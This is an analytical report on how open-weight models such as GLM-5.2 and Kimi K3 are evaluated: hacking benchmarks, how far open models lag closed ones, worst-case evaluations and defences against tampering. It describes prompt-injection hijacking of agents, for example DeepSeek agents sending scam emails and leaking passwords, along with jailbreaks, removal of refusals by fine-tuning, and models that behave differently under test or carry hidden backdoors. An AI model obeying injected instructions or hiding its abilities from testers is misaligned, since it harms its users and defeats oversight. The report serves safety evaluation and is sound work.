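The assessment also used ExploitBench, a hacking test from Carnegie Mellon University that is harder than the one used in May. It covers 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit in stages, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent of the available credit, compared with 38 percent for Opus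 4.8, 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

CAISI then tested how easily an attacker could hijack GLM-5.2 while someone else was using it. For example, an assistant that reads its user's email might obey a stranger's message telling it to forward the user's passwords. CAISI built a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, and hid malicious instructions in them. It chose from 31 publicly available attacks, using whichever worked best against each model in a trial run.

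None of the public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI also ran software that kept generating new attacks, and GLM-5.2 withstood these longer than the other open models but not as long as the American closed ones. The test with generated attacks covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so it is weak evidence for a general ranking.

The result still differed markedly from that of the centre's first report on Chinese models, published in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow such instructions. In the simulation, the DeepSeek agents sent scam emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

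Hijacking harms the person who uses the model. CAISI also tested how readily GLM-5.2 would help a user harm others, using 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as help with sabotage or with evading security software. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added a jailbreak, which is wording meant to stop a model from refusing. CAISI used the most effective of 30 jailbreaks for each model.

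When CAISI asked for the same kind of work without stating a malicious purpose, GLM-5.2 stopped refusing. On each of ten ExploitBench tasks, it kept building attacks for as long as the test allowed. This is hard for any developer to prevent, because people who defend networks build such attacks too. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

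CAISI ran these tests with GLM-5.2's refusals intact, so the results show the least help that a misuser could get.

Z.ai had published no results on hacking, hijacking or safeguards, so a company deciding whether to let GLM-5.2 read its email could learn about these risks from CAISI's tests but not from the developer. Such gaps are common. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND study by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met the set of evaluation practices the study proposed, and most met none of them.

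### Why the scores can be too low or too high

Models tend to look weaker when a test limits how many tokens they can use. In a joint British and American test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 could use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt to break into a simulated company network, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). CAISI's limit of 1 million weighted tokens is tighter, but by less than a factor of 100, because the weighting discounts text that the model rereads.

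An average success rate also understates what an attacker can do by trying repeatedly. Someone with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Price matters too, because a cheaper model allows more attempts for the same money, and tests that give every model the same number of tokens don't account for this. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs.

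Compressing a model may lower its scores slightly. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 with 16 bits for each weight, and CAISI tested an 8-bit version, which takes half the memory but stores each weight less precisely. Z.ai seems to serve the 8-bit version to its customers. CAISI found that this version matched Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test. Neither test involves hundreds of consecutive steps, where small errors could have more chance to build up.

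For the ability tests, CAISI used versions of the American closed models without system-level safeguards, so that filters would not block the work. It left every model's model-level safeguards in place, including GLM-5.2's, which it could have removed itself. When an open model refuses a task, its score therefore understates what a misuser could do with the safeguards removed. The effect on GLM-5.2's hacking score is probably small, because the model refused none of the ten attack-building tasks that CAISI checked. It could be larger in biology, where the model does refuse some questions.

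Testing closed models without their filters also makes them look more useful to criminals than they are. The public gets GPT-5.5 with its filters on and GLM-5.2 with none, so the gap between the two models in ability tests is wider than the gap between the versions a criminal can get.

Models can also score too high by cheating. CAISI has described on its research blog how they do this on agent tests. For example, a model with internet access might look up a published solution to a security puzzle and get the same score as a model that worked it out.

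### What the public results leave out

The largest gap in measurement is in biology. CAISI's published test measures how often a model answers sensitive questions and how much detail it gives. It does not check whether the answers are right, so a model that wrote long but useless instructions would look more dangerous than one that gave a short, correct hint. The general science benchmarks check accuracy, but few of their questions are about weapons.

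The government may know more than it publishes. Its agreements with AI companies allow testing in classified settings, and the companies often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST (2026). It has good reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of which model helps with which step of making a weapon would be useful to people trying to make one.

Tests now cover chemistry slightly better. In October 2026 Scale AI announced DualChem, a 600-question test developed with CAISSI. The questions, which Scale kept unpublished, concern ordinary chemistry that could also serve a harmful purpose. FedScoop reported that about 30 frontier models answered roughly half the questions correctly on average, and that the best model answered about 67 percent correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use.

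Standard tests are also poor at finding behavior that someone has deliberately hidden. A model could write sound code except when a request names a particular company, and a test suite that never used that name would miss the flaw. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models can differ in behavior and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. CAISSI's job includes looking for such backdoors, but the GLM-5.2 assessment includes no test for them.

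The language of a test can change the result. An English-only test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking would have found little censorship. When CAISI evaluated the model in late 2025, its answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with only 7 percent for its answers in English.

The reports also arrive too late to affect a release. CAISI published its findings 22 days after the release of GLM-5.2 and 36 days after the release of Kimi K2 Thinking. Businesses can still use such reports when they choose a model.

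### A tester with an interest in the result

The US government wants American AI companies to win. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's mission includes assessing "adversary" systems and ensuring American dominance of international standards. In October 2026 the White House planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information), which would leave the testers closer to the politicians.

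Choosing the benchmarks in advance prevents CAISI from picking them to suit the results, but it could still choose subjects in which American models are known to be strong, or give those subjects more weight. The set of benchmarks has also changed from one report to the next.

CAISI has nevertheless published findings that the politicians it answers to would not have wanted. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American model, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro usually cost less. It also reported that GLM-5.2 resisted all of the public hijacking attacks.

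The best way to check one government's results is for another to repeat the work with different tests, which open weights make easy. UK AISI used its own set of 70 hacking tasks and found, as CAISI had, that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a closed model. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 did only about as well as the older Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer scenarios, and that the tests may slightly understate the open models' abilities because nobody tuned the models for the tasks.

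## How far do open models trail closed ones, and how much warning does that give?

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. In hacking tests, the open-weight GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched the closed Opus 4.6, from February, a lag of about four months. If the lag stayed roughly constant, a government that saw a dangerous ability in a new closed model could predict when anyone would be able to download a model with the same ability.

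### Counting the days

The calculation is a subtraction, which yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes roughly like this:

lag = D − T

An open model's lag is the time between the first day any closed model had scored at least as high and the open model's release. On Artificial Analysis's index, GLM-5.2 (16 June 2026) matched GPT-5.4 (5 March 2026), a lag of 103 days, or 3.4 months.

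After an open model is released, the lag grows by one day each day until a better open model appears. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on 1 September. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open model and the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag averaged over many days will therefore usually be longer than the lag on release day.

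A single index can hide large differences between tests. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, instead measures the lag for individual scores on 17 benchmarks. For each score, such as 40 percent, it counts the days between the first closed model to pass it and the first open model to do so. OpenAI's o1-preview was the first closed model to pass several of these scores, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 was the first open model to pass them, on 20 January 2025, 130 days later. Raschka also found a 130-day lag for R1, using a different index.

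### Why the estimates differ

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry and Jaeho Lee for the research group Epoch AI, both estimate how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. Epoch AI has also estimated the lag in general ability. CAISI stated a lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro but not for GLM-5.2, so the table's GLM-5.2 figures are calculated from the release dates of the closed models that CAISI found similar.

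| Source | Published | Domain | Open model | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks, two of them not public | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Best available each day since January | Index combining many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | General | First to pass each score | Timed scores on 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months (public tests), 8–10 months (private tests) |
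| CAISI | July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | Similar to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking ability | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 2 months at release, 3 months by December |

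Estimates of the lag differ partly because they were made at different times. CAISI's general estimate fell from eight months to six because Z.ai released GLM-5.2 less than two months after DeepSeek released V4 Pro.

The measured lag depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that open models lag about twice as far on private benchmarks as on public ones, probably because their developers overfit to the public ones. But private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a host that runs a model badly makes the lag look longer. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek's weights itself, and it still found a long lag.

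Researchers also disagree about what counts as catching up. Epoch AI repeatedly resamples its benchmark results to see how much each score could vary by chance, and it treats an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5 percent of the resamples. This gives a lag of four months. If Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would be six months.

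Epoch AI's own scores show how much this choice matters. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. The lag is more than eight months if K2.6 is paired with GPT-5 and five months if it is paired with Gemini 3 Pro. Both of those models' scores fall within K2.6's margin of error, which runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so either pairing is defensible.

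Open models probably trail closed ones by more than four months. Epoch AI put the average gap at 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI took eight and a half months to achieve. Epoch AI also warns that its method may understate the gap, partly because open models do worse on private tests.

The three estimates for hacking agree more closely, all falling between four and seven months. They are not fully independent, because CAISI and UK AISI both tested GLM-5.2.

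Sources differ on whether the lag is shrinking. In UK AISI's hacking tests it has shortened, to six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In general ability, *How far behind are open models* found that the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the gap between American and Chinese models widens on CAISI's chart but stays about the same on Artificial Analysis's index.

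### Kimi K3, four days before the weights

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have withheld the weights. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the assessment to a few tests.

One test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and the institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to do the rest by itself. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

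The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. Real networks are harder to attack than the simulation, which has no defenders, has no penalty for setting off alarms, and was designed to have a route through it.

The other test was ExploitBench, the set of Chrome flaws that CAISI had also used on GLM-5.2. K3 earned 32 percent of the available credit. The best American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder. K3 did not reach the test's top stage, arbitrary code execution, on any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

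K3's one success in ten attempts shows that it can finish the simulated attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often it would. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts, while one that succeeds 30 percent of the time has a 15 percent chance of finishing no more than once. The 95 percent confidence interval for K3's success rate runs from 0.3 to 45 percent. The two most reliable closed models finished six and seven of their ten attempts, and their intervals start at 26 and 35 percent, so both overlap with K3's.

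The average number of steps is better evidence that K3 was behind, because unfinished attempts count towards it too. The 41 failures are also fairly strong evidence. If K3 had a 10 percent chance of achieving code execution on each task, it would fail all 41 only about 1 percent of the time.

ExploitBench scores are safe to compare only when they come from the same report. The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24 percent, but CAISI's own report two weeks earlier gave it 21.4 percent, with a standard error of 0.9. The joint assessment does not explain the difference, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. K3 beat GLM-5.2 by 8 points in the joint assessment, but its lead would grow to nearly 11 points if its score were compared with the earlier figure.

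Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The assessment gave defenders four days' notice of this model if Moonshot kept to its schedule, and they could get a longer warning only from closed models.

### Three to four months to prepare

UK AISI describes the lag as "preparation time". When a closed model shows a new hacking ability, defenders have time to fix their systems until an open model matches it. After that, attackers can use the same ability without a company's filters or account checks.

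In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack. K3 finished it in July, shortly before its weights were due to be released on 27 July. Defenders therefore had between 88 and 117 days, depending on the day in April, before anyone could download a model that had completed the same attack.

That is at or below the low end of UK AISI's four-to-seven-month range. But K3 had finished only once. The best closed models finished more than half of their attempts, and no open model could yet do the same.

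Few defenders could use the whole period. Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to critical industry partners, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*. Those partners could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems, but other organisations, such as small hospitals, could not. On 23 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, in which UK AISI saw a similar jump in hacking ability.

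Three or four months may also be too little warning for slow-moving organisations. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, head of the AI safety group SaferAI, argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, is more optimistic. He says the AI systems that stopped one attack on his company could fend off millions more.

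An experiment on the Firefox browser supports Papadatos's concern. The code for some Firefox security fixes is public before users receive the update, and an attacker can study it to learn about the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. GLM-5.3 could exploit a flaw before users had the fix, even though Barry estimates that it was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking.

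Warning time is still useful if defenders know how to use it. UK AISI cites advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that organisations should invest in basic security and use AI in their defences. Both measures help against many kinds of attack, so an organisation can start on them before it knows which open model will catch up or when.

### Why the next lag may be different

The estimates measure lags that have already ended, or at least how far back one must go to find a closed model that an open model has matched. A government planning ahead needs to know how long open models will take to match today's best closed model, which may be a different length of time. In July 2026, neither K3 nor GLM-5.2 had achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, so that lag had not ended and its final length was unknown.

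Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, could shorten the next lag. It is often cheaper than working out how to produce such answers independently. According to The Decoder, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. If the accusation is true and concerns Fable 5, Moonshot made use of that model within 37 days.

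The Decoder suggests that distillation might also explain why K3 did better on general tests than on hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests, so few examples would have reached Moonshot's training data. The results fit this explanation but do not prove the accusation of distillation, since Moonshot could have trained K3 less on hacking for other reasons. If the explanation is right, the lag depends partly on what closed developers let the public see. Better filters would lengthen the lag, while a leak or a way around the filters could shorten it without warning.

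Unreleased models can make the public's warning shorter than the gap between closed and open models. Raschka notes that companies may reach a score with a private model well before they release one that matches it. Suppose a company keeps a model with a new hacking ability private for three months, then releases it, and an open model matches it four months later. The open developer was seven months behind, but the public had only four months' warning. If the company never released or disclosed its model, the public would learn of the ability from the open one.

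The lag also differs from one ability to another. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro came close to the best American models in mathematics but trailed far behind in hacking. The lag varied within hacking too. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks but nearly seven months behind on The Last Ones, a simulation. V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the simulation it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking. A single average would therefore overstate the warning time for some abilities and understate it for others. None of the estimates in the table measures help with biological weapons, where a wrong guess could do the most harm.

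Low prices can make older capabilities more useful to attackers. At list prices, a full run of The Last Ones cost UK AISI's testers about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, though the extra attempts would not help with a step that V4 Pro can never complete.

Progress can also come in jumps. UK AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. K3 came out only a month after GLM-5.2 and got six steps further on average in The Last Ones.

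Another example is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026, 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2. Z.ai described the new model's hacking abilities as "emergent". noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it used the same base model and that every gain came from post-training, the training that follows the main run. A government watching only for new base models would have missed the improvement.

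Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a major hacking benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). If that result reflected GLM-5.3's general hacking ability, the lag would have been about two months, because Mythos 5 dates from June. Barry's estimate of six to seven months is more credible, because it comes from an outside group and does not depend on a benchmark that the developer chose to publicize. But Barry's estimate appeared in October, two months after Z.ai's announcement.

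*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, then spent two weeks on safety evaluation with vetted security partners before releasing the weights. Governments and companies that had counted on a lag of several months had those two weeks to react to Z.ai's claimed scores, but they had no independent estimate to check them against.

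## What could someone who alters the model get out of it?

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a test about the stages of making a biological weapon because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to get better at biology. The copy scored above the company's estimate for human experts, which was about 20 percent. The original score, though accurate for the published model, didn't show what a determined person could do with the download.

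CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 have the same limitation because CAISI left the model's refusals in place. A worst-case evaluation tests what a model can do after a capable adversary has removed its safeguards and trained it for misuse.

### Why ordinary tests give only a lower bound

A test of the released model measures the least that an attacker could get from it. The model may refuse to give information that it could provide. An attacker can also train the model on examples from a hazardous field, or connect it to a web browser and other software that the testers did not use. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

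In a worst-case evaluation, testers first decide how skilled an adversary to imitate, what data that adversary could collect and how much computing power they could buy. They train the model to stop refusing requests, train it further on material from the hazardous field and give it tools. Then they run the same tests on the altered model, the original, and existing open and closed models. Comparing the altered model with the original shows how much the alteration achieved. Comparing it with existing models helps testers judge the marginal risk.

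Tse and colleagues call worst-case evaluation a necessary step before any frontier open-weight release. It raises the lower bound on what an attacker could extract, by an amount that depends on how hard the testers tried. Their description of the results as an upper bound is too strong, because testers who fail to make a model dangerous have shown only that their own attempt failed. Someone with better data might succeed, and the weights will still be available when better training methods arrive.

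### Choosing an adversary

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for the AI safety organisation Concordia AI with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2. The framework divides potential misusers into four groups. The last column of the table matches each group with a test that would imitate it.

| Actor | What they can do with the weights | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model with published jailbreaks and ready-made tools | Try known jailbreaks and any altered copies already online |
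| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit it on a single machine with public tools | Remove the refusals cheaply |
| Professional teams | Retrain the whole model and build agents around it | Train it for the hazardous field and add tools |
| Well-resourced actors | Use expertise, data and computing power comparable to a developer's | Do the same with a budget in the millions |

A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. This already happens, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* counts thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A tester who imitated only the typical criminal would miss the altered models that criminal can get from someone more skilled.

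*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, by James Zhang of Tsinghua University, rates adversaries on six attributes, each with four or five levels: technical sophistication, knowledge of the hazardous field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Zhang's two examples are a radicalised microbiology graduate who acts alone with less than $1,000, and a criminal gang of five with between $50,000 and $1 million. Altering a model's weights requires the fourth of five levels of technical sophistication, which neither the graduate nor the gang reaches, so both would depend on a copy that somebody else had altered.

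Worst-case evaluations should assume that an attacker can spend millions of dollars, even if most would spend far less. Zhang estimates that large-scale malicious fine-tuning costs $1 million to $10 million. He also cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. But a wealthier group could publish its altered model for others to use, and a few groups do have the money. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent roughly $69 million, in 2026 dollars, on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin.

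Most developers are vague about which attackers they have in mind. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve companies and found phrases such as "low-skilled actor" with no explanation of what they meant. The start-up Magic was unusually specific, describing a malicious computer science student who spends three months and $1 million on computing. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading open-weight developers, had largely published no such descriptions. If one company's tests assume the attacker is a student and another's assume a state laboratory, their results can look comparable when they are not.

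### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The most thorough published example is OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, released with gpt-oss in August 2025. It considers an adversary who has machine-learning expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend at least $1 million on computing, but could not have trained a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers began with a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b and used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones. To remove refusals, they rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability in science. They then trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser, and another to solve hacking puzzles using a browser and a command line.

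The biology training made a large difference, partly because the model stopped refusing. The altered model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's own tests and scored lower on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 on these, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

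In the test that opened this section, the altered gpt-oss did far better than the released version. But its score was within the margin of error of those from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba's open models, whose refusals OpenAI had also got around. On this test, the altered model therefore gave a would-be attacker little that other open models didn't. The results were less reassuring on a set of unpublished troubleshooting problems from working biologists, where both the original and the altered gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models.

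The hacking training achieved very little. OpenAI trained the model on 264 puzzles and tested it on harder, professional-level ones, where any improvement was within the margin of error. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time poorly and giving up too soon. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional set. That many attempts would be feasible when searching published code for flaws, but would probably set off alarms on a live network.

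OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to biological risk but would not significantly advance what models could do. This conclusion relies on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level for biology, the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the altered gpt-oss was no better than o3, it was below that level too. Any error in the rating of o3 would therefore also apply to gpt-oss.

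The study has other weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They used little training data and simple tools. They did not try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. They retrained only gpt-oss, not its open rivals. OpenAI also ran most of the tests itself on a product it wanted to release, although SecureBio's involvement makes this less of a concern.

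The hacking results are also out of date. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network without any special training by the testers. The finding that extra training barely helped gpt-oss may not apply to a model that is much better at hacking to begin with.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies no frontier open-weight model other than OpenAI's whose developer had reported such a test before release. Its survey of the ten most-downloaded model families ended in October 2025, so it would have missed later tests. The closest published government work is UK AISI's study of fraud, which included two open-weight models that someone had already trained not to refuse requests. The study did not involve training a frontier model to be more capable in a hazardous field.

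### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, propose a simple measure of how much a model's safeguards conceal:

safety gap = dangerous capability with safeguards removed − dangerous capability with safeguards intact

For gpt-oss, the gap on the weapon-stages test was more than 20 percentage points. The model did not refuse hacking tasks, so removing refusals made almost no difference there.

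Dombrowski and colleagues used several methods to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. They measured the models' hacking and biochemical abilities, how often they refused requests, and how well they still wrote. The gap in dangerous abilities between models with and without safeguards widened as the models got larger.

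This is probably because larger models know more, while refusals hold down the scores of large and small models alike. Suppose a small model and a large one both score 5 percent on a test of hazardous knowledge with their safeguards intact, so the test shows no difference between them. If the small one scores 15 percent without safeguards and the large one scores 60 percent, the gaps are 10 and 55 points.

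Tse and colleagues recommend that developers estimate the future gap before training, when they decide how large a model to build. But the evidence comes from two families of models from 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has about seven times as many weights as the largest model in either, so the same trend may not continue unchanged.

The gap alone is also a poor measure of danger. A model that never refuses anything has a gap of zero, however much it could help a terrorist. Governments therefore need the model's score without safeguards as well as the gap.

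### Defences that stay with the weights

OpenAI's researchers expected that even small open-weight models could reach the High level if progress continued. Safe releases would then need new methods, such as ways to stop people from training a model for certain tasks. Developers have four main options, and the table gives the published results for each. In one training step, a computer processes a batch of examples and adjusts the model's weights once.

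| Defence | When the developer applies it | What it withstood | What got around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | After the main training | Very little | A small number of harmful examples |
| Unlearning | After the main training | Often only dozens of steps | Further training, in one case on ten unrelated examples |
| Tamper-resistant training | After the main training | Several hundred steps in tests by outsiders | Longer training or a different kind of attack |
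| Filtering the training data | Before the main training | Up to 10,000 steps | Supplying the missing information in a prompt |

Unlearning means training a finished model to lose its knowledge of a subject. Tse and colleagues' ten-example result suggests that the knowledge usually survives in the model's weights. The examples had nothing to do with the hazardous subject, so they could not have taught it. The extra training must have made knowledge the model already had accessible again.

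Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model resist attack, often by simulating harmful fine-tuning and adjusting the weights so that the fine-tuning fails. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) sets out what such a defence has to achieve, using two measures of prediction error. Harmful loss is the model's average error in predicting answers that fulfil harmful requests, and capability loss is its average error on ordinary tasks. A model that gives each correct next token a 1 percent chance has a loss of about 4.6 (−ln 0.01), while a 50 percent chance gives a loss of about 0.7.

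An attacker needs both the harmful loss and the capability loss to be low, because a model that complies but no longer makes sense is useless. The defender can therefore try to keep the harmful loss high or to make the capability loss rise whenever someone trains the model for harm. But the attacker decides how long to train, so a defence that lasts for 500 steps may fail at 1,000. *A Few Steps Further* finds that these defences erode as training continues.

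Developers of such defences often report much better results than outsiders do. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, developers claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while independent attackers have broken the best defences within several hundred steps. The defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

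### Keeping the knowledge out

Data filtering removes documents about a hazardous subject before the main training, so the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject from scratch, which takes more training and requires the right documents.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for filtering dangerous material out of training data. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, removed material related to biological threats from a dataset and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. They then attacked the models by training them for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted these attacks much better than models with defences added after training, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. Filtering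 took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

The study shows that the filtered model, which is about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, resisted the attacks that the team tried. Casper, who works at UK AISI, made too strong a claim when he said in a University of Oxford announcement that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". An attacker with enough suitable data and computing power could presumably teach a filtered model what an unfiltered one learned in ordinary training.

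The step counts in the table also exaggerate the difference between filtering and the other defences. They come from different models and different attacks, and teaching a model a body of science takes more training than teaching it to stop refusing.

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. The company roughly halved several sets of biology data before training the model. Its researchers then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that was trained on the full amount. After they trained away both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as they would have expected without the cut.

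The two results are compatible. OpenAI reduced the amount of biology in the data, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all of one hazardous part of it. A model trained on half as many biology papers can still learn most of the same facts, so filtering seems to work only if it is thorough. A developer's statement that it "filtered hazardous data" is not very informative without details of what it removed.

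Even thorough filtering has a serious weakness. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included the relevant information. By late 2026 an open-weight agent could search the web or read a folder of papers, so an attacker might supply the missing knowledge without further training the model. Some unlearning methods stopped models from using supplied information, but fine-tuning reversed the effect. It is still unclear how far supplied documents make up for missing knowledge in long, difficult tasks. Human experts are better than novices at finding and using information in their own field, and models that already know a field may have the same advantage.

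Filtering training data appears to work for whole scientific fields, but not for general habits such as rudeness or for very narrow topics. Hacking is especially difficult to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Moonshot cut back the hacking data used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, but this reduced the model's hacking ability only modestly. A worst-case evaluation would show how much of that reduction an attacker could reverse.

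Some researchers want to hold back part of the model instead. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes a release in which users can retrain most of the weights but a small, safety-critical part stays protected, for instance by encryption. Its threat model excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected part, on the grounds that this costs much more than ordinary fine-tuning. That may be true, but a well-resourced attacker could afford it. Tse and colleagues mention training hazardous abilities into separate modules and leaving those modules out of the release. So far, researchers have shown this only at small scale.

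### What researchers have not solved

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists 16 problems, about half of which concern training and worst-case testing. Casper and O'Brien are its first two authors, so its fairly favourable view of filtering is not independent of their own study.

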